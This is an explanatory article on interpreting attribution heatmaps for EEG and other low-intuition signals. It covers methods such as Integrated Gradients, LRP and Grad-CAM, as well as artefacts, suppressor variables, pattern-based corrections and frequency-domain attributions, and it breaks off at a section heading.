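# Reading attribution heatmaps where human intuition is weak: ambiguity and subjective bias in EEG and similar signals

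## What a heatmap shows and what an EEG recording contains

An attribution heatmap uses colour to show how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. When a model labels a photograph "dog", the heatmap colours every pixel, and a viewer can see whether the strong colours fall on the dog or on the lawn behind it. Researchers use these maps to check whether a model reaches correct answers for the right reasons, to find faults in the training data, and sometimes to look for previously unknown patterns.

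Most of the methods that produce these heatmaps were developed for images. Researchers have since applied them to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and to heart recordings and other measurements that look like wiggly lines to most people. Heatmaps of these signals are just as easy to produce but much harder to interpret. To read one for EEG, it helps to know where its values come from and what scalp electrodes pick up, which includes much more than brain activity.

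### How the numbers come about

An EEG recording X has C channels, one per electrode, and T time points. A model takes X and returns a score F(X), for example a score for "this person is imagining a movement of the left hand". An attribution is a number for how much one part of the input contributed to that score, according to a particular method. The attributions for the whole recording form a C × T table, with one number for each electrode at each time point, and the heatmap shows this table in colour.

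Three seconds of EEG from 118 electrodes at 301 time points yield more than 35,000 numbers, so researchers usually average them. In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe the common method, which is to average over time to get one number per electrode, then interpolate between the electrodes to fill a drawing of the head. The smooth gradations in the resulting topographic map come from the interpolation, not from the model.

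A contribution is always relative to something, so Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attributions relative to a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of a signal. For photographs, they suggest a black image.

The simplest method, gradient times input, borrows from linear models. If $F(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, then input $i$ plainly contributes $w_i x_i$. A deep network has no single weight per input, but it does have a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that input, and the slope can stand in for the weight:

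$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

A slope describes a function only near one point, so it can miss an input's overall effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with a one-input network, $F(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 higher than at x = 0, and only x could have raised it. Yet the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the attribution is zero too.

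Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope of ½, times the distance of 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. However, someone has to choose the baseline. Cui and colleagues used a recording of zeros, which may be a less neutral choice for EEG than a black image is for photographs. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, removed electrodes at random from test recordings. One model, BrainOmni, lost 12.8 percentage points of accuracy when they set the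 missing channels to zero but only 2.4 when they left those channels out, so for that model, at least, a flat line is an unusual input rather than a missing one.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It treats the output score as a stock of "relevance" and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each unit j splits its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in:

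$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to j. If two units feed 3 and 1 into a unit with relevance 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the relevances at the input add up to F(x). A positive value is evidence for the class, and a negative value is evidence against it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several different rules can satisfy, so the name alone does not specify the calculation. For one of the two networks that Cui and colleagues tested, LRP is identical to gradient times input.

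Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, does not start at the input at all. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the data; each filter k produces a feature map $A^k$ showing where it responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted maps and sets everything negative to zero:

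$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

A Grad-CAM map has only the resolution of the layer it comes from, which was 14 × 14 cells in the image networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software then stretches the map over the input. By design, the map doesn't show evidence against the class, so a blank area can mean either that the area was irrelevant or that it supported another class.

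Two sound methods can give different attributions for the same prediction. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the entire output. The Shapley method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, credits each input with half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the broader point that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They add that most attributions describe associations. These do not show how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature itself, unless further assumptions hold, and authors rarely state those assumptions.

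### What a scalp electrode picks up

An EEG electrode measures voltage. When large numbers of neurons in the cortex receive input at the same time, their small currents add up, and a trace of them reaches the scalp. *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes* gives the range as 5 to 300 microvolts (millionths of a volt). Puce and Hämäläinen (2017), in *A Review of Issues Related to Data Acquisition and Analysis*, explain that the skull and scalp smear and weaken the signal. Each electrode therefore records a blend of signals from many brain regions, and its neighbour records a similar blend. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, warn that attributions to single channels can mislead because the electrodes correlate so strongly. A model may rely on either of two electrodes that carry nearly the same signal, and the heatmap will then show a difference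 between them that does not exist in the brain.

Electrode names follow the 10–20 system, which spaces the electrodes at 10% or 20% of the distance between landmarks on the skull. *Ratio Indexes Based on Spectral Electroencephalographic Brainwaves for Assessment of Mental Involvement* lists the letters: Fp for prefrontal, F for frontal, C for central, T for temporal, P for parietal and O for occipital. Odd numbers are on the left, even numbers on the right, and a z marks the midline. For reading heatmaps, three places are worth memorising:

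- Fp1 and Fp2 sit on the forehead, just above the eyes.
- C3 and C4 sit over the motor cortex. C3, on the left, is near the area that controls the right hand.
- O1 and O2 sit at the back of the head, over the visual cortex.

The label names a spot on the scalp. It does not say where the voltage came from.

EEG researchers also sort the signal by frequency. *Resting-state EEG associated with clinical measures to predict upper limb motor recovery* uses typical limits: delta from 0.5 to 4 Hz (cycles per second), theta from 4 to 8, alpha from 8 to 13, beta from 13 to 30 and gamma from 30 to 60. Other papers use slightly different limits. Some rhythms are associated with particular activities. When a person imagines moving a hand, for example, the rhythm over the matching part of the sensorimotor cortex weakens. Brain-computer interfaces use this change to let people steer a device by imagining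 movements.

An EEG recording also contains artefacts, which are signals that do not come from the brain. At the front of the head, the eyes are the worst source of them. The eyeball carries a standing voltage between cornea and retina, and when the eyes turn, the scalp becomes more positive on the side they turn towards, as *Detection of Unfocused EEG Epochs by the Application of Machine Learning Algorithm* describes. According to Jiang, Bian and Tian (2019), in *Removal of Artifacts from EEG Signals*, eye signals are generally many times larger than the EEG. They are strongest at frontal electrodes but can also appear at distant ones, and the abrupt jumps of the eyes can be mistaken for gamma activity, according to *EEG-Informed fMRI*. *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity* puts eye movements at 3 to 15 Hz, a range that spans theta and alpha, so filtering by frequency does not remove them.

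Muscles in the jaw, face and neck add electrical activity to the recording whenever a person talks, swallows or clenches their teeth. This activity ranges from 0 to over 200 Hz and overlaps heavily with the beta band. Jiang and colleagues consider it especially hard to remove because so many muscle groups produce it. The heart adds two signals. A pulsing blood vessel under an electrode produces a slow wave at about 1.2 Hz, and the heart's electric field reaches the scalp with every beat, most strongly at the electrodes low on the back of the head, which are nearest the heart.

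Laboratories clean their recordings before they train a model, but Jiang and colleagues found no agreed best procedure for all artefacts. The artefacts that remain often help a model make predictions, because people look towards things, relax their jaws when they get sleepy and tense up when they concentrate. Training a model only for accuracy does not discourage it from using the signals these movements produce.

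### From map to model, and from model to world

A reading is a claim someone makes from a heatmap, such as "the model uses eye movements". It involves two steps, which people often take at once. The first, from map to model, is to claim that the signal at particular electrodes and times changed the model's score. The second, from model to world, is to claim that this signal came from a particular source, such as the motor cortex, the eyes or the jaw.

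Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the model uses. Plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to be important, and a heatmap can have either quality without the other. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, observed that people judge a heatmap by comparing it with their prior idea of what is relevant, and argued that the field also needed an objective measure. In one of their examples, a heatmap that colours in the whole of a handwritten 3 looks sensible but does not explain how a classifier tells a 3 from an 8, where the gaps on the left side matter.

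A small invented example shows how a perfectly faithful map can lead to a false reading. A model has to decide whether a person is imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. During the recordings a marker appeared on the left of the screen for "left" and on the right for "right", and people glanced at it. The model is linear and uses two electrodes, F7 near the left temple and F8 near the right:

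score for "left" = F7 − F8

On one trial the person glances left. F7 reads +20 microvolts, F8 reads −20, and the score is 40. Gradient times input assigns 20 to F7 (1 × 20), 20 to F8 (−1 × −20) and 0 to every other electrode. The attributions add up exactly to the output and fully account for how this simple model produced it. The voltage came from the eyes, but a reader who expects to find movement planning in the frontal lobes sees two frontal patches and writes that the model has picked up movement planning. A more faithful attribution method would not have prevented this mistake. Attribution methods work on the recorded voltages, and the recording doesn't include their source, so the map would have been identical if the same voltages had come from the cortex.

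Cui and colleagues describe a model that distinguished drowsy drivers from alert ones using a single EEG channel. It had learned to use bursts of alpha and theta activity, but also muscle activity. Muscle activity may be a good cue for an alarm in a car, but it is a confound if the model is used to support a claim about the drowsy brain.

Širca and colleagues treat their attribution maps as a "plausibility test" and call a pass "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a model decodes EEG in a trustworthy way. They are clearly right that a pass is not sufficient. It is fair to require one of a model, but a map should not be judged by whether it looks plausible. If a model relies on eye movements, a faithful map should look implausible to anyone expecting motor cortex, and that map would be very useful to a researcher. A model that had found something new in the brain would also find the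 test hard to pass.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice, select and interpret evidence so that it fits what a person already believes. It can affect the reading of a heatmap most when the reader draws conclusions about the world from what the model does, because several explanations fit the same heatmap and the reader chooses one. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, a study of one large EEG model, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that inspecting heatmaps by eye, as they did, is open to "subjective bias".

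### From single trials to foundation models

Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to EEG, in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*. They trained a small two-layer network on recordings from ten people. Five imagined moving the right hand or a foot, and the other five imagined moving the left or the right hand. The standard tool for this task, CSP-LDA, finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differs most between the two classes. It also produces scalp maps, but these summarise all the trials of a class, whereas LRP produces a map for each trial and each time point within it.

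Sturm and colleagues hoped to use that resolution to see why a classifier had failed on a particular trial, to interpret anomalies in patients, and to study the trial-to-trial variation that averaging removes, for instance during decision-making. They also hoped to make deep networks acceptable to neuroscientists, who want to learn about the brain and have little use for a classifier that is merely accurate. In the abstract, they describe their network's performance as "comparable" to that of CSP-LDA, but it did worse for eight of the ten people and averaged about 75% correct, against 82% for CSP-LDA.

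The averaged LRP maps closely resembled the CSP maps, and on trials that the network classified correctly and with confidence, the relevance was concentrated in small areas over the sensorimotor cortex. This is evidence of plausibility. Data preparation also helped, because the network received only the signal strength between 9 and 13 Hz, the band that contains the motor rhythm, so much of what it could use was settled before training began. However, the filter did not exclude eye signals, which overlap that band. On trials that the network got wrong or was unsure about, relevance appeared at the back and front of the head, which the paper suggests "may indicate the influence of visual activity and of eye movements", though it reports no test of this. Cui and colleagues, summarising the study seven years later, dropped the "may" and described visual activity as an artefact, although it is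 brain activity.

Researchers now explain EEG foundation models in the same way. These are large networks trained on unlabelled recordings, often thousands of hours of them, and then adapted to particular tasks. Most are transformers, which multiply learned quantities together in a way the original LRP rules do not cover, so Širca and colleagues and Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used an extended version called AttnLRP. Shama and colleagues ran LRP, Integrated Gradients and two other methods on five foundation models. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) offers gradient methods, Grad-CAM and methods that mask parts of the input through a single interface.

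Ma and Wang also give the results to a large language model, which writes a report for an expert to review. As an example of what clinicians need, they describe inferring a high level of attention from suppressed alpha waves in the occipital lobe. A sentence stating that inference combines two steps, from map to model and from model to world, which the reviewing expert has to separate.

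## Why heatmaps are easier to check on photographs than on EEG

Most people can roughly check a heatmap of a photograph without training. They recognise what is in the brightly coloured region and compare it with the model's answer. If the answer is "horse" and the colours fall on a horse's head, nothing looks wrong. If they fall on a photographer's watermark in the corner, the viewer may have found a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what the task's designers wanted to measure. Researchers also call the use of shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him.

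Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, tested the recognition step on its own. They showed people only the regions of a photograph that an attribution method had ranked highest and asked them to classify the picture. With regions from Grad-CAM, people found indoor scenes and landscapes easy to classify but objects hard. With regions from another method, XRAI, they found objects easy but indoor scenes and landscapes hard. So even among photographs, recognition depends on the kind of picture and on the method. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model used those regions, because people can recognise a region that the model ignored.

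People looking at an EEG heatmap usually cannot recognize what a highlighted part represents. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues call kinds of data with this problem "low-intuition domains" and count EEG among them. The problem has several causes, which call for different remedies.

### What a viewer cannot recognise in EEG

A patch of a photograph can show an ear or a wheel. A single time point in an EEG recording is just a voltage, and the feature that matters may be a rhythm, which no single time point contains. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, demonstrate the problem with a network simple enough to understand completely. It separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz, using two filters they built by hand, one for frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one for frequencies above. When they applied Integrated Gradients, the map highlighted time points at regular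 intervals along the wave. Someone who didn't already know how the network worked would struggle to infer from this pattern that it measures frequency, because slow and fast waves pass through the same voltages and differ only in how quickly they do so. A map over frequencies makes this network easy to read, but the person making the map has to suspect that frequency matters.

Relations between electrodes are even harder to see. Suppose two electrodes always carry a 10 Hz rhythm of the same strength, starting at a random point in its cycle. The two signals rise and fall together in the first class and move in opposite directions in the second, so neither electrode alone reveals the class. A model can solve the task by multiplying the two voltages at each time point and averaging the products. The result is positive for the first class and negative for the second. Integrated Gradients with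 a baseline of zero splits every product equally between the electrodes, so the averaged map shows two spots of the same colour. A reader will probably conclude that the model uses the activity at these two places, although only the timing between the electrodes differs between the classes.

The blurring by the skull and scalp, which mixes many sources at each electrode, adds to the difficulty. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, write the mixture as

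$$x = A s + \varepsilon$$

where x holds the voltages at the electrodes, s holds the activity of the sources and ε is noise. Each column of A is an activation pattern, which states how strongly one source appears at each electrode. A heatmap of the electrodes colours the entries of x, but the reader wants to know about s.

A highlight at one electrode can have several explanations. If it is low on the back of the head, it could come from the visual cortex, the neck muscles or the heartbeat. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they trained models to predict whether people in a virtual-reality experience felt positive or negative. The heatmaps were consistent across training runs, but most of the highlighted electrodes lay near the muscles of the face and neck, and the researchers could not reach a firm interpretation. People who feel good may smile, so muscle activity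 is at least as plausible an explanation as brain activity.

Finally, an EEG recording has no visible outlines for the colours to follow or miss. The only shapes on a drawing of the head come from interpolating between electrodes, and they look just like maps of brain activity. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues prevented that confusion by giving each electrode its own flat-coloured cell. This removes the misleading shapes, but the reader still has no true outlines to check the colours against.

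### Suppressor variables

In all these cases, the highlighted signal has something to do with the label, and the difficulty lies in naming it. A model can also depend on a channel that contains no information about the label whatsoever. Haufe and colleagues explain this with two channels. Let s be the signal of interest, which is +1 in one condition and −1 in the other, equally often. Let n be noise that is independent of s, such as interference from the heartbeat. Both have a variance of 1. Channel 1 records the signal plus the noise, and channel 2 records only the noise:

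$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

If n follows a normal distribution, a model that sees only channel 1 is right about 84% of the time. A model that sees only channel 2 can do no better than guess. A model that sees both can subtract one from the other:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + n) - n = s$$

This model is always right. Its weights are (1, −1), so a map of the weights colours both channels equally strongly, although channel 2 contains no information about the condition. Channel 2 helps the model only by cancelling noise in channel 1. An input like this is called a suppressor variable.

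Maps of single trials are more confusing still. Here are two trials from the same condition, with attributions from gradient times input:

| | s | n | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Attribution to channel 1 | Attribution to channel 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Trial B | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The condition and the output are the same in both trials, but the noise alone reverses the colours. On trial A, channel 2 looks like evidence against the condition, and on trial B it looks like the only evidence for it.

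Keeping only the top-ranked channels doesn't solve the problem. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The same problem can occur across time. If a model detects the brain's response to a stimulus by comparing the voltage after it with the voltage before it, both periods receive large weights. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the brain was already responding before the stimulus appeared.

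Checking that the highlight is stable does not help either. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels, in which they knew where the signal was. Across the data sets, the classifiers consistently put large weights on a group of channels without any label-related activity. A significance test would have correctly confirmed those weights as real, because the classifiers needed them to remove the noise.

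*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of "important": influencing the model's decision and being statistically related to the target. Channel 2, a suppressor, is important only in the first sense. A map that highlights it is faithful to the model, which uses channel 2 and would make mistakes without it. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the map that something related to the condition is happening at channel 2.

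So in EEG, a highlight on the forehead electrodes can be interpreted in opposite ways. The model may be using eye movements to guess the label, which would be a shortcut. Or it may be using the forehead electrodes to subtract eye signals from the other channels, as a careful researcher would want. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) note in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that attribution methods do not distinguish between these two cases in practice.

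### Which attribution methods highlight suppressors

Wilming and colleagues worked out what a range of methods do in a more general version of the two-channel problem. The noise in the two channels has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, and only channel 1 carries the signal. The weights of the best possible classifier then have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

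The weight on the suppressor is zero only if the noise in the two channels is uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.8 and channel 1 is three times as noisy as channel 2, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the informative channel. Neighbouring EEG electrodes pick up much of the same noise, so we should expect large suppressor weights in EEG models.

Most popular methods pass the suppressor's weight on to the map. Wilming and colleagues show this for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values). For linear models, LRP scores also reduce to the weights, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). Tests that measure how much accuracy drops when a feature is removed or shuffled also assign importance to the suppressor. These tests, too, measure what the model uses, so they can't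 serve as an independent check on this point.

A few methods do assign zero to the suppressor, and all of them use the statistics of the data as well as the model. Wilming and colleagues therefore propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That rule is sensible for anyone who uses a heatmap to learn about the brain, but poor for an engineer who needs to know what happens when an electrode falls off, since losing a suppressor can ruin the predictions.

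### From weights to patterns

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues offer a correction. A model that extracts a signal from the data has weights w, and the researcher wants to know the activation pattern a, meaning how strongly that signal appears in each channel. With a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix of the data times the weights:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

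In the two-channel example, channel 1 has a variance of 2, because s and n each contribute 1. Channel 2 has a variance of 1. The two channels share only n, so their covariance is 1. This gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 - 1 \\ 1 - 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance of each channel with the model's output. The output here is s, which is present in channel 1 and absent from channel 2, so channel 2, the suppressor, gets a value of zero.

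In the 64-channel simulation, the classifiers' weights correlated with the true location of the signal at between 0.44 and 0.76, and the corrected patterns at between 0.96 and 0.99. Haufe and colleagues also tried the correction on five minutes of real EEG from a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed. They extracted five components with strong alpha rhythms. The weights were largest over the centre of the head for all five, even though three of the components came from the back. A single source in the brain fitted each corrected pattern with a correlation of at least 0.96, but fitted none of the sets of weights better than 0.56. Researchers have since used the correction on other kinds of brain data. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, applies it to linear classifiers of brain scans before interpreting which connections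 matter.

A corrected pattern also has limits. It hides channel 2, which the model depends on, so showing both what the model uses and where the signal appears takes both maps. Nor does it remove shortcuts. If a model identifies imagined hand movements from sideways glances, the eye signal varies with the model's output, so the corrected pattern will show the electrodes near the eyes as clearly as before. When two processes occur together, the pattern for one also includes channels that belong to the other. Haufe and colleagues point out that data analysis cannot determine whether the link between the two processes comes from the brain or from the design of the experiment. And if the model extracts the signal badly, leftover noise appears in the pattern, so a pattern from a model that barely beats chance is not very reliable.

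### How far the correction extends to nonlinear models

Haufe and colleagues proved that each linear model of this kind has exactly one such set of patterns. Deep networks have no single set of weights to correct, but they have the same problem with suppressors. Other researchers adapted the idea to deep networks as PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) report in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that these adaptations performed poorly on nonlinear tests with suppressors.

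Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, a method that applies the correction separately around each input. It first fits a linear model that imitates the network near that input, as LIME does. It then weights the training examples by their similarity to the input and calculates how each feature varies with the linear model's output. Features that only help to cancel noise should drop out, as channel 2 did.

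They illustrate this with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The label depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, and d is noise. The best model calculates

$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

The slope of this function with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is almost never zero, so gradient-based maps highlight the suppressor on nearly every input. PatternLocal gives the suppressor a score of zero, but that calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood the correlations in the noise fade, so the method returns roughly the uncorrected weights. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to preserve those correlations but narrow enough for a linear model to approximate the network.

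PatternLocal also did well on artificial images in which the relevant pixels were known, beating the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. In the hardest setting, however, where shapes moved and rotated over correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tested the method on these images and on brain scans with artificial lesions, but not on EEG. It assumes that examples line up with one another. EEG electrodes stay in the same places, but an ongoing rhythm is at a different point in its cycle on every trial, so time points generally do not line up. Gjølbye and colleagues call such maps "suggestive rather than definitive". Someone reading a heatmap from a deep EEG network should therefore assume that some highlighted channels may be suppressors.

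### When photographs are hard to check too

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether seeing what a heatmap highlights in a photograph is enough for people to check it. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed on each. The caption always matched the picture for one network and was random for another. To find out what each network relied on, they measured how well it performed on pictures without captions.

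They then recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw maps from one of the two networks, four pictures at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Participants identified the more important input only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment used two attribution methods, and whenever the maps from one led people to the right answer, the maps from the other did not.

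These people could easily recognise a cab or a word, and they had only two explanations to choose from, far fewer than an EEG reader has. They still couldn't tell from the colours which of the two mattered more to the model.

Part of the reason may be that attribution methods favour eye-catching structures, and printed words have many sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. The networks trained with the shortcut performed worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, which showed that they relied on it. But when the researchers added the watermark to test pictures, all five attribution methods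 highlighted it for all the networks, even those that had never seen it in training. The watermark's presence explained at least 45% of the variation in how much importance its area received, while whether it had been a shortcut explained at most 3%. A viewer who took a highlighted watermark as a sign of a shortcut would have been right about one group of networks and wrong about the other two, even though their maps were very similar.

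In other photographs, the evidence is not visible. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built detectors for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. People can use such photographs to claim refunds they are not owed, and the researchers wanted to know whether a heatmap could justify a rejection. People can easily recognize the products in these pictures, but the traces of AI generation are statistical regularities spread over the whole image.

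One of their detectors scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even on products it had not been trained on. But the genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated pictures to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had largely learned to recognise the file format. Compression affects every part of a picture, so a heatmap can't single it out. If the heatmap highlighted a shoe, a viewer would look for something odd about the shoe.

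Kuturin and colleagues repaired the detector, then tested maps by blurring the highlighted regions and measuring how much the output changed. On photographs in which AI had altered one area, 12 of 17 kinds of map did better than random highlighting. On fully generated photographs, only 8 did. A plain edge filter put its strongest highlight inside the altered area 65% of the time, more often than any attribution method that produced a usable map for every picture. A highlight on the altered object would look like a convincing explanation to a moderator, but the edge filter produces one without using the detector. The researchers did not test how people read the maps.

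Heatmaps are easier to check on photographs because viewers can often recognise the evidence, though not when it is a compression trace. Some other signals also have recognisable features. On an ECG, a physician can compare a highlight with the named parts of a heartbeat. When Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained a model to detect heartbeats in EEG, they knew in advance that the signal should be strongest at the electrode nearest the heart, and the map highlighted that electrode. Most EEG tasks have no such landmark. Even with photographs, as the captioned pictures show, a viewer who can name everything in the highlighted region may still need another test to find out which part of it the model used.

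## Choosing how to display the attributions

Whoever makes a heatmap has to decide what the attribution values refer to, how to combine thousands of them, what to do with negative values and how to turn the result into colours. Each decision can change how people interpret the heatmap, even though the model and its prediction stay the same.

### Explanation domains

The explanation domain is the representation in which the attributions appear. By default, it is the model's input, which for EEG is the voltage at each time point. But a signal is also a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a set of EEG channels is a mixture of sources, so a researcher can also ask how much each wave or source contributed to the model's output.

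A network that Kechris and colleagues built by hand shows how much the domain can matter. It separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz using two filters, which divide the signal at 2.5 Hz. After each filter, the network sets negative values to zero and averages over time to measure the strength of the signal that passed through. For a 1 Hz wave, the result is large after the low-frequency filter and almost zero after the high-frequency one.

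The map over time points barely showed this, but the map over frequencies has a single highlight, at 1 Hz for the slow wave and at 4 Hz for the fast one. Kechris and colleagues also prove that if the wave has amplitude a and the filter multiplies it by b, the attribution is ab/π at the wave's frequency and zero everywhere else. With a = b = 1, that is 0.32, the network's entire output. When they tested waves of many frequencies one at a time, the attributions showed which frequencies each filter lets through.

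Their method is called Cross-domain Integrated Gradients. Let T be a transformation that turns the signal x into a new description z, and let T⁻¹ turn it back. Placing T⁻¹ in front of the model makes z the input, and Integrated Gradients then works as before:

$$a_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, (F\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\Big(z' + \alpha\,(z - z')\Big)\, d\alpha$$

Here z′ is the transformed baseline, and F∘T⁻¹ turns z back into a signal and then runs the model on it. For frequencies, each $z_i$ is a complex number that gives the strength and timing of one wave. The method adds the contributions of its real and imaginary parts.

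Turning z back into a signal gives the original x, so the attributions still satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to F(x) − F(x′), in every domain that the method allows. Maps in different domains are different ways of dividing the same total, and completeness gives no reason to choose one over another.

The previous section also described a model that multiplies the voltages of two electrodes, whose map credits both equally. Suppose we describe the two voltages by their sum, p = x₁ + x₂, and their difference, q = x₁ − x₂. The product is then

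$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{p^2 - q^2}{4}$$

If both electrodes read 2, the output is 4. A map over electrodes gives 2 to each, whereas a map over p and q gives 4 to the sum and 0 to the difference. If the electrodes read 2 and −2, the output is −4. The first map then gives −2 to each electrode, and the second gives 0 to the sum and −4 to the difference. The map over p and q shows directly that the output depends on whether the electrodes move together, but people would only think to draw it if they already suspected this.

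### Heart rate and seizures

Kechris and colleagues computed frequency maps for a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor in a wristband. A clean signal contains a wave at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that rate, and arm movements add other waves. In one example, the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, and the map highlighted the two heart waves. In another, it was off by 27 beats per minute, and the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. These cases would have been very hard to tell apart on a map over time points, because every time point contains both pulse and movement.

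They also removed the 3% of frequencies with the highest attributions, which changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average. Removing the top 3% of time points changed it by only 10. This supports the frequency maps, but the comparison is uneven because a pulse occupies few frequencies and nearly all time points. Removing a few time points cannot change the estimate much, whichever ones a method picks. Removing random frequencies changed the estimate by 9 beats per minute, which is better evidence that the frequency ranking was informative.

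For a model that detects epileptic seizures from EEG, they used independent component analysis (ICA), which unmixes the channels into components that are as statistically independent as possible. In one 19-channel recording, the component with the highest attribution contained most of the seizure activity, a spike-and-wave pattern repeating about 4.5 times a second. Muscle activity was in the lower-ranked components, which got little or no attribution. Across recordings, keeping only the top component changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, while keeping only a random one changed it by 0.44.

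A map over sources can also remove suppressor variables. In the two-channel example from the previous section, the model calculated x₁ − x₂ = s, and on trial A the channels received attributions of 3 and −2. If ICA recovered the signal s and the noise n perfectly, s would get 1 and n would get 0, because the output doesn't depend on n. In practice the unmixing is imperfect. ICA assumes that the sources are independent, that their statistics stay the same throughout the recording and that there are as many sources as electrodes. Someone also has to judge whether each component comes from the brain, the eyes or a muscle, so part of the ambiguity moves from the map to the component labels.

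### Virtual inspection layers

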